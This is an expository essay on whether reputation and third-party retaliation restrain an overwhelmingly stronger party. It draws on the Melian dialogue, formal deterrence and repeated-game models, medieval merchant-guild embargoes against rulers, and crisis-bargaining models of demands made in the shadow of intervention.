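# Whether Reputation and Third-Party Retaliation Restrain a Stronger Agent

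## The strong agent, the target and the outsiders

Deterrence means that someone refrains from an act because of what would follow it. Usually the victim would retaliate, by fighting back or breaking off dealings. A victim far weaker than its attacker can do little of either, so any restraint must come from third parties, who may step in at once or deal differently with the attacker from then on. Game theorists, political scientists and economic historians have studied when this prospect restrains a strong party and when it fails. But an audience can also be a reason to attack, if cruelty to one victim makes the next one pay up without a fight.

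### Melos, 416 BC

Both possibilities appear in the Melian dialogue, a passage in Thucydides' *The Peloponnesian War* that, according to the politics site Good Authority, became a founding text of the realist school of international relations. In the sixteenth year of the war between Athens and Sparta, an Athenian fleet of 38 ships landed about 3,400 men on Melos, an Aegean island whose people descended from Spartan colonists and had at first stayed neutral. Thucydides presents the negotiation as an exchange of speeches, which he reconstructed because he was in exile at the time. The Athenian envoys begin by refusing to discuss justice, which they say counts only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

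The Melians therefore appeal to Athens's own interest, warning that if it attacks a neutral, every other neutral will expect to be next and will become an enemy in advance. The Athenians reply that the mainland cities enjoy their freedom and will be slow to take precautions. They worry instead about islanders outside the empire and resentful subjects inside it, who would see an independent Melos as proof that Athens was afraid. They conclude that Melian friendship would hurt Athens more than Melian hostility. They also doubt that Sparta will rescue Melos, because the Spartans seldom attack without superior force and are unlikely to cross a sea that Athens controls.

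The Athenians offered to let Melos keep its land if it became a tribute-paying ally. The Melians refused and held out behind their walls until the winter, twice capturing parts of the besiegers' lines. After they surrendered, the Athenians killed all the grown men they had captured, sold the women and children as slaves and sent 500 colonists to live on the island. Nobody had come to help the Melians. Thucydides reports that in the same months the Spartans put up with Athenian plundering from Pylos without breaking their treaty, Corinth opened hostilities over its own quarrels, and the rest of the Peloponnesians stayed quiet.

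Athens lost the war twelve years later, which seems to vindicate the Melians in part. Xenophon's *Hellenica* describes the night in 405 BC when Athens learned that its last fleet was lost. No one slept, because the citizens expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and to other small peoples. The Spartan admiral Lysander gave the surviving Melians their island back, and Plutarch's *Life of Lysander* counts this among the acts that all the Greeks watched with pleasure. Critics of Athens went on citing Melos for another century, according to the encyclopedia article *Athens and Melos*.

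The timing does not fit, however, because the neutrals moved against Athens only in the winter after it lost an entire expedition in Sicily in 413 BC, three years after the siege. Later in the same *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 edition), Thucydides writes that they thought Athens would probably have come for them next had it won in Sicily, that the war now looked short, and that joining it would do them credit. Their fear was much like the one the Melians had predicted, but it had not moved them while Athens was strong, and in this passage Thucydides ties it to Sicily and does not mention Melos. Athens's power was the main thing that had changed since the siege. The defeat also did not refute everything the envoys had said. They had told the Melians that a defeated power had less to fear from a rival empire such as Sparta's than from its own subjects in revolt. When Athens finally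 sued for peace, Corinth and Thebes wanted the city destroyed. According to Xenophon, the Spartans refused, citing Athens's service in the Persian wars, and instead required it to tear down its walls, give up all but twelve of its ships and follow Sparta in foreign policy.

Later events did not support the Athenian theory either. The example of Melos should have frightened Athens's subjects into obedience, but they were eager to revolt as soon as the army in Sicily was lost, including some who lacked the means to do so.

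### Retaliation, reputation and credible threats

Athens is the *strong agent*, the party that can harm another with little direct risk from its victim. Melos is the *target*, the weaker party that the strong agent may attack, rob or coerce. The *outsiders* are everyone not yet involved, including the mainland neutrals, the Spartans under their treaty, the subject islands, and anyone else the strong agent has not thought of. A *provocation* is an act by the strong agent that gives outsiders a reason to intervene or withdraw cooperation.

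Outsiders can respond in two ways that are often confused. The first is *third-party retaliation*, in which they use force, embargo or exclusion to punish the aggressor for harming someone else. A Spartan landing on Melos would have been retaliation. The second is to treat the aggressor differently later, which doesn't require outsiders to make a sacrifice over someone else's injury, as retaliation does. A neutral city that learns of the massacre and closes its harbour to Athenian ships is protecting itself, because it has revised its opinion of the Athenians. Changed treatment can also favour the aggressor, as when a subject city that had planned to withhold its tribute hears the same news and pays.

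How outsiders respond depends on what they come to believe about the strong agent. A *reputation for resolve* is others' belief that an agent will fight rather than give way. A *reputation for restraint* is their belief that it will leave alone those who do not threaten it or who comply. The Athenian envoys at Melos wanted a reputation for resolve, and the Melians warned them that gaining it would damage their reputation for restraint. Athens no longer spared cities just because they were harmless, but it still let a city that submitted keep its land. Bosworth (1993), in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, interprets the whole exchange as centred on the choice between joining the empire on favourable terms and resisting to destruction.

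Another difficulty is that a threat of retaliation doesn't restrain anyone who expects its maker not to carry it out. A *credible threat* is one its maker would find worth carrying out when the time comes. Slantchev's *Military Threats* formalizes this test. One state holds a good that another demands. The holder can threaten war, the challenger can back off or press on, and if it presses on, the holder must fight or give way. Fighting is worth *pv* − *c* to the holder, where *v* is the value of the good, *p* is the chance of winning and *c* is the harm it suffers from war. Giving way is worth −*a*, where *a* is the damage to its reputation. The threat is credible only if *pv* − *c* is greater than −*a*. If it is not, the challenger always presses on.

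An outsider faces much the same choice but has less to gain, since what is at stake belongs to someone else. Suppose the outsider values saving the target at 10, would lose 5 by fighting, and would lose 3 in reputation by backing down after a threat. With a 30% chance of winning, war is worth −2 to it, which is better than −3, so it carries out its threat. If the strong agent's superiority cuts that chance to 10%, war is worth −4 and the outsider backs down. Slantchev limits his model to two states in a single crisis. He grants that real leaders also think about non-aligned states that are watching, and that his model can include concerns about later reputation only as numbers in the payoffs.

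### The deterrence condition

Let *g* be the strong agent's gain from a provocation, after subtracting the cost of overcoming the target. With probability *d*, outsiders learn of the act and identify who did it. Given that, they retaliate with probability *r*, and retaliation costs the agent *L*. The agent has its gain in every case and suffers the loss only when identification and retaliation both happen, so on average the provocation is worth *g* − *d* × *r* × *L*. If leaving the target alone is worth nothing either way, an agent that cares about averages has no reason to attack as long as

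*g* ≤ *d* × *r* × *L*.

Suppose an attack would gain the agent 10, with a 0.8 chance of identification, a 0.5 chance of retaliation and a loss of 40 from retaliation. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 40 = 16, which exceeds the gain, so the agent holds back. If the agent grows stronger, so that outsiders are half as likely to act (*r* = 0.25) and do half the damage when they do (*L* = 20), the expected loss falls to 4 and the agent attacks, even though the target and the chance of identification are unchanged. Because the terms multiply, halving both *r* and *L* quarters the expected loss. Cutting each by 21% would have been enough to bring it just under 10.

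The Athenians replied to the Melians that their subjects would take mercy for weakness. To account for this, the condition for restraint needs another term, *s*, for the harm the agent suffers by sparing the target. The agent then holds back only when *g* + *s* ≤ *d* × *r* × *L*. With the first set of numbers, it attacks if *s* is above 6. At Melos *d* was practically 1, since the fleet came openly and the negotiation was no secret, so the two sides were arguing over *r*, *L* and *s*.

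The condition also treats retaliation as all or nothing, and it leaves open what determines *r*, which is the harder problem. An outsider's willingness to act depends on what it expects the other outsiders to do, and on what it expects from the strong agent afterwards.

### Repeated games and the security payoff

Losses from lost cooperation are usually spread over time. Game theorists model them with *repeated games*, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can base each action on what the others did before. A *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, gives the present value of a payoff of 1 received one period later. At 0.8, a payoff of 10 is worth 8 now if it comes next period and 6.4 if it comes the period after. For a discount factor δ, a loss of 10 in every future period adds up to 10 × δ/(1 − δ), which at 0.8 is 40. The *L* of the example could therefore be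 the loss of a trade worth 10 a period that outsiders end permanently. Impatience can undo deterrence, as strength can. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would value the same loss at only 10, so its expected loss would be 4 and it would attack.

An agent's *security payoff* is the most it can guarantee itself whatever all the others do, so it limits how much they can take away. Game theorists call it the minmax payoff and usually describe it as the lowest payoff to which opponents can hold a player who responds to them as well as possible. As Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, no equilibrium, in a single encounter or a repeated one, gives a player less than this on average. A player who expected less would switch to the strategy that guarantees more.

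If players are patient enough, an equilibrium can yield any set of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each player more than its security payoff. This result is called the *folk theorem* because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. In the proof, everyone follows an agreed pattern, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its security payoff for long enough that it loses more than it gained.

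In the crudest version of the proof, the punishment lasts forever, and the punishers might prefer to stop, so the threat need not be credible. Aumann and Shapley, and also Rubinstein, solved this problem for players who do not discount the future. In their versions, players punish only long enough to wipe out the offender's gain, and anyone who fails to punish is punished next. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to players who do discount. Their result always holds for two players, and it holds for more if the payoffs meet a condition that makes it possible to reward those who carried out a punishment. Patience still matters. In a prisoner's dilemma they use as an illustration, both players defect in every period if the discount factor δ is below one half, and lasting cooperation becomes possible at one half. The threshold is one half because each player gets 1 per period for cooperating,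 a lone defector gets 2, and both get 0 after cooperation breaks down, so cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), which reaches 2 when δ is one half.

The folk theorem shows only that restraint is possible, which is limited comfort for the weak. Outsiders can punish every attack on a small party in one equilibrium and ignore such attacks in another, provided the target receives a little more than its security payoff, which may be close to nothing. The result also depends on assumptions about who is connected to whom, and *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) attempts to characterise the networks of players for which it holds. *Repeated Games With Intervention* (2011), written for designers of communication protocols, proves that adding a party with the power to intervene can enlarge the set of payoffs that patient players can sustain, and can let them do so with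 simpler strategies.

### What "overwhelmingly stronger" means

The security payoff limits *L*. Suppose the strong agent earns 13 a period while outsiders deal with it normally, and could secure 3 a period if all of them turned on it. They can take away at most 10 a period, or 40 in present value at a discount factor of 0.8. If the agent becomes self-sufficient and well armed enough to secure 8, the limit drops to 20. If it can secure the full 13, the outsiders can't threaten it with any loss.

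An agent is *overwhelmingly stronger* when it would gain more from the provocation than it would lose even if it were certain to be identified and to face unanimous retaliation. With a gain of 10 and the other numbers as before, this holds once the agent's security payoff exceeds 10.5.

An agent stronger than its target loses less in attacking it, which raises *g*, but this advantage does not change what outsiders can do. Athens could crush Melos, but it could not withstand most of the Greek world once those states had joined the war. Some agents can beat any single outsider but not all of them together, and their security payoff depends on whether the outsiders can coordinate. Fudenberg and Maskin note a technical version of this point. With three or more players, opponents who randomise jointly, on a signal their victim cannot see, may hold it to a lower payoff than they could by randomising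 separately. They set the possibility aside, as did most of the literature on repeated games.

There are five views on whether and how outsiders restrain a strong agent. One is that outsiders who organise a collective embargo, as medieval merchants did, can restrain a ruler whom no single victim could hurt. Another is that a strong state that expects others to come to the target's aid may demand less when bargaining before any attack, and so never provoke them. A third is that the outcome depends on what observers infer from the agent's behaviour, since an early fight can scare off later challengers, as in the chain-store game, while in other settings only restraint wins cooperation. Sceptics answer that deterrence stops working when the agent is superior enough, because a power that dominates all others within its reach (a *hegemony*) has little left to lose. The last view is that an agent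 that cannot be sure who is watching may have reason to hold back even when every outsider it knows of is weak.

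## Collective retaliation: how medieval merchants restrained rulers

A merchant who took goods to a foreign port in medieval Europe was at the mercy of its ruler, who could seize the cargo or let the townspeople take it. At Boston in England, in or shortly before 1241, English traders quarrelled with Flemish merchants over an unpaid loan, then broke into their lodgings, put six of them in the stocks and robbed the rest. Merchants could seldom count on rescue from home, because attacking a distant port was costly and stone castles favoured the defender. Long-distance trade nevertheless grew quickly between the eleventh and fourteenth centuries.

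Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchants made this growth possible by organising. A *merchant guild*, an association that supervised the trade of merchants from one town or region, could call on all its members to embargo a ruler who had wronged any of them. The ruler is the strong agent here, the wronged merchant is the target, and the other merchants are the outsiders who retaliate. Greif restated the model and its history in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (2006).

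### The ruler's temptation

In the model, *x* merchants visit a city each period and together trade goods worth *f*(*x*). This total rises with the number of merchants up to *x*\*, the *efficient volume of trade*, and falls beyond it. The ruler collects a toll τ on each unit of value traded and spends *c* protecting it, so an honest ruler earns (τ − *c*)*f*(*x*) per period.

A dishonest ruler withholds protection from a fraction ε of the merchants. He still collects their tolls but saves the cost of protecting them, which raises his payoff for that period to (τ − *c*(1 − ε))*f*(*x*). The cheated merchants pay the toll and their trading costs but get nothing for their goods. Greif notes that the saving, ε*cf*(*x*), can also stand for the gain from confiscation. The ruler can choose which merchants to abandon. In Constantinople, for example, attackers twice destroyed or plundered the Genoese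 quarter without harming other Italians.

The same choice recurs in every period. To a ruler with discount factor δ, an income of 1 in every later period is worth γ = δ/(1 − δ) today.

Suppose the value of trade is *f*(*x*) = *x*(2 − *x*), where one unit of *x* might be a thousand merchants. This value peaks at 1 when *x* = 1. Let protection cost 0.05 per unit of value, the toll be 0.10 and the discount factor be 0.9, so that γ is 9. At the efficient volume, an honest ruler earns 0.05 each period, and his future income from trade is worth 9 × 0.05 = 0.45.

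### When only the victims stay away

Suppose first that merchants travel alone and don't learn how the ruler treats the others. Each keeps coming back until the ruler cheats him, then never returns. At the efficient volume of trade, the ruler will cheat however patient he is, although the folk theorem might suggest that a patient enough ruler would behave well for the sake of future tolls.

The reason is that one merchant more or fewer makes no difference to the total value of trade at the peak of *f*. When one stays away, the others trade correspondingly more. The ruler's toll is a share of that total, so he loses no future income by driving off the marginal merchant, and he saves the cost of protecting that merchant today. In symbols, cheating a very small fraction of merchants changes the ruler's payoff at the rate *cf*(*x*\*) − γ(τ − *c*)*x*\**f*′(*x*\*). The slope *f*′(*x*\*) is zero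 at the peak, so only the gain *cf*(*x*\*) remains.

In the illustration, cheating a fraction ε of the merchants saves the ruler 0.05ε. Trade then falls from 1 to 1 − ε² in every later period, which costs him 0.45ε² in present value. As ε shrinks, the loss falls faster than the gain, so cheating pays whenever ε is below one ninth. The ruler does best by cheating one merchant in eighteen, so no merchant could be sure of escaping.

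Merchants in this position can still trade safely at a lower volume, where each of them is worth something to the ruler. With the numbers above, honest trade is possible with up to 16/17 of the efficient number of merchants, so they lose little by being unorganised. The loss is much greater when the ruler is less patient. If δ is 0.6 instead of 0.9, honest trade is possible with only up to half the efficient number, and a quarter of the value of trade is lost.

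Rumour limits how many merchants a ruler can profitably cheat, but it does not protect small groups. Suppose that whenever the ruler cheats some merchants, up to *K* times as many hear of it and stay away. If *K* is 5, cheating a fraction ε drives off 5ε of the merchants and costs the ruler 0.45 × 25ε² = 11.25ε². Cheating then pays only when ε is below 1/225. For any fixed *K*, the ruler can choose so few victims that his revenue hardly falls even if everyone who hears about them leaves.

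This result depends on news spreading only in proportion to the number of victims. The model also excludes any conclusions merchants might draw from a colleague's absence, on the ground that such inferences mattered little in practice. Greif accepts that good informal communication would reduce the need for organisation. *The Emergence of Property Rights Enforcement in Early Trade* (2007), an agent-based simulation, attributes some protective effect even to uncoordinated embargo pressure.

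### What a guild's announcement changes

Now suppose a guild watches the ruler. It discovers cheating with a probability at least as large as the fraction of merchants cheated, and when it does, it announces an embargo that every merchant hears about. Merchants come to the city as long as the guild has never announced an embargo. The guild has no power over its members at this stage. Its advantage over the rumour network is that whatever it learns reaches every merchant, even if it is no better informed than the network was.

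The ruler still gains ε*cf*(*x*\*) by cheating a fraction ε. With probability ε or more, he now loses all his future income from trade, worth γ(τ − *c*)*f*(*x*\*). These are the terms of the deterrence condition *g* ≤ *d* × *r* × *L*, with *d* equal to ε and *r* equal to 1. Both sides contain ε and *f*(*x*\*), which cancel, so the ruler stays honest if

*c* ≤ γ(τ − *c*).

In the illustration this is 0.05 ≤ 0.45, so a full embargo deters cheating on any scale. The ruler now compares his saving with the income from the *average* merchant, which is substantial even when trade is at its peak. Under individual boycotts he compared it with the income from the *marginal* merchant, which was nothing.

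The condition amounts to requiring a toll of at least *c*/δ, about 5.6% in the illustration. A ruler has little to lose from an embargo if he barely covers his costs or expects to be overthrown next year. Merchants can make themselves somewhat safer by paying higher tolls, which give the ruler more to lose. Because the threat of an embargo works only through the ruler's profit on trade, a guild could not use it to protect people whose presence earned him no money.

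A ruler who profits from foreign trade benefits from being open to punishment. Edward I of England observed in 1283 that poor protection of foreign merchants' property kept many of them away, to the detriment of the whole kingdom. His promises alone could not bring them back, because merchants knew he would be tempted to break his word once they arrived. A guild able to punish him would make his promises believable. Greif and colleagues use this to explain why powerful rulers allowed foreigners to organise on their territory, when a ruler interested only in keeping merchants weak would have forbidden it.

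### Why embargoes tempt merchants to break them

The announcement works in the model because merchants expect the ruler to cheat anyone who trades during an embargo. That expectation is consistent with his interests in the narrow sense that, if he believes nobody will come next period whatever he does, he has no reason to spend money protecting the few who came today.

Greif doubts that a real ruler would behave like this. A city desperate for trade would be more likely to welcome embargo breakers, and its promises to them would be credible. When most merchants have left, each one who remains brings in more trade, so the ruler has more to lose by driving him away. In the illustration, a merchant accounts for trade of 1 per unit of *x* at the efficient volume, and for nearly 2 when hardly anyone else is there. Wronging some merchants thus makes the ruler's promises to the rest more believable.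 Embargo breakers can expect safety and good terms, perhaps even a lower toll.

If merchants can leave and return as they please, they will therefore break the embargo until trade is back at the highest volume that individual boycotts can protect. In the illustration, that volume is 16/17 of the efficient number of merchants, and trade at that volume is worth 288/289 of the full amount. The weakened embargo costs the ruler only about 0.0016 in present value, whereas cheating one merchant in 17 saves him 0.0029, so the threat does not deter him even though every merchant hears about the offence.

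A guild that can punish its own members can stop them from breaking an embargo, so the ruler again faces the loss of his whole income from trade. Many medieval guilds held exclusive trading rights in their home towns, and a member who ignored an embargo could lose his share of the profits. Flemish regulations of 1240 barred anyone who defied the guild's decisions from selling, lodging or eating with the other merchants, or storing his wool and cloth in ships with them. The regulations also fined any merchant who broke this ostracism five shillings. During an embargo on Novgorod, the Germans punished smuggling with death and confiscation.

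The case of Tommaso Gentile shows how seriously Genoa took its embargo on Tabriz, in Persia. Gentile was travelling to China in 1343, while the embargo was in force, when he fell ill in the Pamirs and went home by the shortest road, which passed through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to the board that oversaw Genoa's overseas trade. The board acquitted Gentile because illness had forced his route and he had carried no merchandise.

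### Bruges, Norway and Tabriz

An embargo could work without much organisation when a ruler wronged a whole group of merchants. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged Jewish merchants from the Maghreb a 10% tariff instead of the 5% that Islamic law prescribed. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he withdrew the extra charge. Because he had openly wronged all of them at once, they didn't need a guild to inform them of the offence.

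The German merchants in Bruges had more trouble protecting their rights. In 1252 they obtained trading privileges there for their *Kontor*, an office through which Germans abroad managed their common affairs. Bruges repeatedly violated the privileges, and in 1280 the Germans moved their trade to Aardenburg together with most of the city's other foreign merchants. After two years of negotiation led to a new agreement, the Kontor returned. Bruges then respected the rights of the other foreigners, including the well-organised Italians and Spaniards, but ignored its agreement with the Germans.

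Greif attributes the difference to what each group could threaten. The Kontor had authority only over Germans in Bruges at the time. It could not punish merchants in their home towns, so other Germans could have come to trade during an embargo, and the city knew this.

The German towns began to solve the problem in 1284, after Norwegians plundered a German ship. The towns stopped exporting grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. A chronicler reports a famine so great that the Norwegians had to make amends. Norway's geography made it unusually easy to blockade, and the retaliation hurt people who had nothing to do with the attack. When Bremen refused to take part, the other towns excluded its merchants from every Kontor, and they coined a word for expelling a city, *Verhansung*.

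From 1307 to 1309 the Germans, acting alone this time, imposed another embargo on Bruges. It succeeded, although the much broader embargo of 1280 had failed them. Bruges kept to the charters agreed in those years, and trade in Flanders flourished for about half a century.

A new dispute arose around 1350, when Bruges refused to compensate the Germans for losses they had suffered in Flanders during the war between England and France. The towns had by now formed a league, the Hansa, which held its first general assembly in 1356 and took control of the Kontor. In 1358 it declared an embargo and threatened any disobedient town or merchant with permanent exclusion. Bruges offered privileges to several towns to divide them. Kampen, which was then outside the league, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. In 1360 Bruges agreed to written terms detailed enough to leave little room for one-sided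 interpretation.

Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, describe this embargo as much less complete. Merchants from both Hansa and non-Hansa towns smuggled goods throughout, and the Flemish rulers afterwards rewarded the chief embargo breakers, Kampen and Nuremberg, with commercial privileges. They concede that Flanders suffered economically. The two accounts are compatible if a large group of merchants could hurt Bruges badly enough without stopping all trade, which would require less cooperation than the near-unanimity Greif emphasises.

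In Tabriz, the threat of losing trade failed to deter the ruler from mistreating foreign merchants, though the city did lose business as a result. He confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders in 1340, and Genoa forbade its merchants to trade there. In 1344 he sent ambassadors who promised full compensation and good treatment. Genoa lifted the ban and its traders flocked back, but the ruler failed to protect them. Many lost their lives, and the material damage came to 200,000 lire. When a later ruler invited the Genoese and Venetians to return, they were eager to recover the trade but stayed away because he could not give the guarantees they wanted.

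Each of these embargoes followed an offence that the threat of an embargo had failed to prevent. When the threat works, there is no offence or embargo for a chronicler to record, so evidence of deterrence has to come from changes in how rulers treated merchants once the merchants were better organised. The contrast within Bruges after 1280 is the strongest evidence, because the same city treated organised and disorganised foreigners differently at the same time. But the cases are few, and the Italians and Spaniards may have had other advantages.

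### Did guilds need to police their own members?

In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) dispute the claim that embargoes required internal enforcement. They point out that medieval merchants usually demanded compensation and boycotted a city only if it refused to pay. Adding this demand to the model changes what merchants who break an embargo can expect.

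In their version, the guild suspends trade until the ruler has repaid what he gained, with one period's interest. In the illustration, a ruler who has cheated a ninth of the merchants has saved about 0.0056 and owes them about 0.0062 a period later. Paying restores full trade, worth 0.45 from then on, so he pays at the first opportunity. A merchant who comes alone during the boycott offers him far less. The ruler intends to settle with the guild anyway, and he has no reason to protect that merchant in the meantime. The guild won't defend someone who defied it either, so the merchant expects to be cheated and stays away without being forced to.

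The same reasoning applies to a group of embargo breakers if they do not form a rival guild. The condition for honest trade is again *c* ≤ γ(τ − *c*). *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (2018) defends this conclusion again.

There is historical evidence for the compensation argument. The ruler of Tabriz offered compensation in 1344, and in 1407 the English government negotiated payment to Hanseatic merchants robbed by pirates, to avert an embargo. But German towns would hardly have posted warships in the Danish straits or expelled Bremen if they had trusted every merchant to stay away out of self-interest. The argument shows that a boycott could sustain itself under favourable expectations, but it is less reassuring for a guild whose members doubt that the ruler will ever settle.

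Von der Fehr and Harbord make a more basic criticism, that the original model may overstate what the ruler saves by cheating. The model assumes that a ruler who cheats a fraction ε of the merchants saves that fraction of his whole protection bill. They suggest that he might save only the difference between the cost of protecting everyone's trade and the cost of protecting what the remaining merchants would trade without the others. In the illustration, his gain then shrinks from 0.05ε to 0.05ε², while individual boycotts still cost him 0.45ε². He therefore loses money whatever fraction of the merchants he cheats, and they don't need a guild to deter him.

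The guild also becomes less necessary if the ruler's costs depend on the number of merchants instead of the value of their trade. Total net value then peaks where the marginal merchant still adds to toll revenue, so his threat to leave may have some effect on the ruler. However, von der Fehr and Harbord acknowledge that the original result stands if the ruler gains by taking the merchants' goods, as happened in Tabriz, so their objection is stronger when a ruler neglects merchants than when he robs them.

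They also ask how much trade a guild would want. To keep the volume at *x*\*, it must limit its membership and protect only members, but it may prefer to admit even fewer merchants and raise the profit of each. In the illustration, profit per merchant falls steadily as numbers grow, so members want as few colleagues as possible. The guild cannot go below 16/17 of the efficient number, however, because the ruler can trade honestly with non-members.

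### Guilds as partners of rulers

Dessí and Ogilvie reject the view that guilds acted as a check on rulers. They argue that most merchant guilds were associations of local traders who never needed protection abroad. The guilds' own rulers granted them monopolies in return for lump sums, cheap loans and military help. Guilds abroad were typically branches of these local guilds.

They explain the bargain by a problem of tax collection. A ruler cannot tell whether local demand is strong or weak in a given year, but a local tax collector can. In a good year the collector reports a bad one and keeps part of the revenue. The ruler could charge him in advance for this opportunity, but collectors in this period seldom had much capital. A group of merchants could pool enough money to pay up front. The ruler therefore takes an advance payment and a later fixed sum from the merchants, exempts them from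 other taxes and lets them exclude competitors. The ruler and the merchants' guild gain at the expense of consumers and the traders it excludes.

Greif had already rejected the simpler theory that guilds were cartels, arguing that cartels reduce trade, whereas trade tended to expand after rulers made agreements with foreign merchants. Genoa's trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before 1160. After a security agreement in 1161 that lowered customs fees only slightly, it rose to 1,057 lire and stayed at that level. Greif also argued that guilds admitted newcomers who paid an entry fee. Dessí and Ogilvie answer that guilds sometimes set the fee prohibitively high for particular groups, such as craftsmen, and restricted entry by sex, religion, ethnicity or residence. They also find no evidence that promises of security made to guilds worked better than promises made to individual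 merchants. The Genoese figures cannot settle that point, because they show how trade changed after an agreement but do not isolate what a guild added to it.

The two sides disagree less if they are describing different organisations. Dessì and Piccolo (2008), in *Two is Company, N is a Crowd?*, develop another collusion model for local guilds, in which merchants can monitor trade more cheaply than a tax collector because they are already in the market. They call it potentially complementary to the 1994 theory, which concerned guilds of foreigners. An organisation founded to share monopoly profits with one ruler could later use its discipline against another. Greif regards home monopolies as a source of this discipline, since a guild could take that valuable privilege from a member who broke ranks abroad.

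Two of the historical objections in Dessí and Ogilvie bear on whether outsiders can restrain a ruler, regardless of why guilds were formed. Large ports usually had half a dozen or more foreign guilds, which competed bitterly and sometimes fought in the streets. When a ruler wronged only one of them, the others could take its business. Pisan merchants boycotted Sicily in 1137 after its ruler confiscated their goods, but the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. When Venice boycotted Alexandria and Beirut, merchants from smaller nations kept trading with both cities. The solidarity that deterred rulers existed within guilds but seldom between them, and a ruler could exploit this by choosing his victims by nationality.

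The other objection is that naval force may explain some of the restraint attributed to embargoes. After the ruler of Ceuta confiscated Genoese goods in 1231, Genoa attacked him by sea. Venice threatened rulers with naval retribution if they violated its merchants' privileges, and the king who ruled Barcelona used diplomacy and military threats on behalf of its merchants in Tunis and Alexandria. The model leaves out force because attacking a fortified port was expensive, but this reason applies better to a German town facing Bruges than to an Italian naval power in the Mediterranean. Where a fleet backed the merchants, the ruler did not have all the military power, so his restraint is weaker evidence that the threat of losing trade was enough to restrain him.

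Greif himself writes that after 1360 the Hansa's disputes with foreign cities were mostly about privileges, no longer about security, and that it used its strength to crush competing groups of traders.

### When the weak misuse the threat

A group that can punish a ruler for wronging its members can also threaten him when he has done nothing wrong. In *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, Barron and Guo (2020) model this threat with one long-lived party and a series of short-lived partners, such as an employer who hires a new worker in each period. The worker chooses how much effort to make, the employer decides what to pay, and the worker then sends a message. All later workers can read the message, but they see nothing else of what happened.

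If workers report honestly, their messages make cooperation possible. An employer who cheats a hard-working employee gets a bad report, and later workers stop making any effort for her. Fear of this loss leads her to pay. Now suppose each worker can tell her in advance which report he will send for which payment, and he keeps his word. If a bad report would cost her 60 in future business, she would pay a good worker up to 60 to avoid it, but she would also pay 59 to a worker who had done nothing and threatened her with the same report.

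Shirking is then more profitable than working, because the worker gets almost the same pay and saves the effort. Every worker reasons this way, so the employer can expect no effort in the future. She then has nothing to lose from a bad report and stops paying as well. The threat of a bad report, which had supported cooperation, now destroys it. Barron and Guo prove that every equilibrium of this game has zero effort and zero pay in every period.

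They do not expect every partner to behave like this in practice, but they cite cases in which some did. A group of Airbnb hosts changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and deterred refund requests by writing scathing reviews of guests who complained. Early eBay sellers similarly threatened buyers with bad ratings. At a General Motors plant in Fremont, California, in the 1980s, workers used the threat of formal grievances to get away with absenteeism and drug use, and the plant eventually closed.

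The remedy is to make a worker's power to punish depend on his own conduct. Barron and Guo call the harshest punishment he can trigger his *leverage*. If an investigation gives even imperfect evidence of effort, and a bad report triggers punishment only when that evidence favours the worker, he has a reason to work, because working gives him more leverage. Investigating what the employer paid usually does not help, because it cannot show whether the worker deserved the money. A valuable continuing relationship can also help, since the worker can later reward the employer for refusing to give in to extortion. The amount of effort this supports depends on the relationship's value to them.

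False accusations affect a strong agent's decision to attack in the same way as weaker retaliation. Suppose that outsiders would retaliate with probability *q* even if the agent left the target alone. Its expected loss from holding back is then *q* × *L*, and it refrains from attacking only if *g* ≤ (*d* × *r* − *q*) × *L*. With the earlier figures of a gain of 10, a 40% chance of retaliation and a loss of 40, the expected loss from an attack is 16, which deters the agent. If it also faces a 20% chance of retaliation when innocent, holding back reduces its expected loss by only 8, which is less than the gain of 10, so it attacks.

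Medieval merchants took some precautions against unfounded grievances. In 1261 merchants from five towns, among them Ghent, Ypres and Douai, agreed that no member would trade with any English wool seller who cheated one of them and refused to make amends. They also appointed one man in each town to examine complaints and try to persuade the wrongdoer to settle. Trading cities usually gave a guild the right to information about its members' disputes with the authorities and with other traders.

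## How expected intervention limits what a strong state demands

In the guild model, the ruler cheats first and the merchants respond with an embargo, but states in a dispute usually bargain before anyone fights. The strong state makes a demand, the target gives in or resists, and outsiders decide whether to join if a war starts. Since the strong state chooses how much to demand, outsiders can affect how much it takes even when they don't stop it from taking something.

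### Demands, concessions and a possible third party

Political scientists call models of this kind *crisis bargaining*. Suppose the target holds territory worth 1 and the strong agent demands a share *x* of it. If the target refuses, they fight over that share. The agent wins with probability 0.8, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, whoever wins. Refusing gives the target a 20% chance of keeping *x*, which is worth 0.2*x*. Even if the agent demands everything, that is no more than the 0.2 the target gives up by fighting, so the agent demands everything and gets it.

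Suppose an outsider is certain to fight on the target's side, which reduces the agent's chance of winning to 0.5. Resistance is then worth 0.5*x* to the target, so it will fight any demand above 0.4. Going to war for the whole territory is worth only 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to the agent, so it does better by demanding 0.4, which the target hands over.

*Target Concessions in the Shadow of Intervention* (Yuen 2009) uses a formal model to show that targets concede to a stronger state even when third-party intervention is certain. The expected intervention deters the stronger state from making larger demands, and the target prefers accepting the smaller demand to fighting a war. Scholars of deterrence and alliances had tended to blame such concessions on unreliable protectors. The model leaves aside targets that resist to protect their own reputation.

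Many outsiders will fight over a large conquest but not over a small one. In *Deterring Intervention* (2000), the political scientist Suzanne Werner argued that attackers therefore moderate their aims to keep third parties out. In the illustration, suppose the outsider joins only if more than 0.6 of the territory is at stake. The agent then demands exactly 0.6, and the target gives way because it would have to fight alone. The outsider never acts, but the prospect of its intervention lets the target keep 0.4 of its territory instead of losing it all. If a protector had been certain to fight, the target would have kept 0.6.

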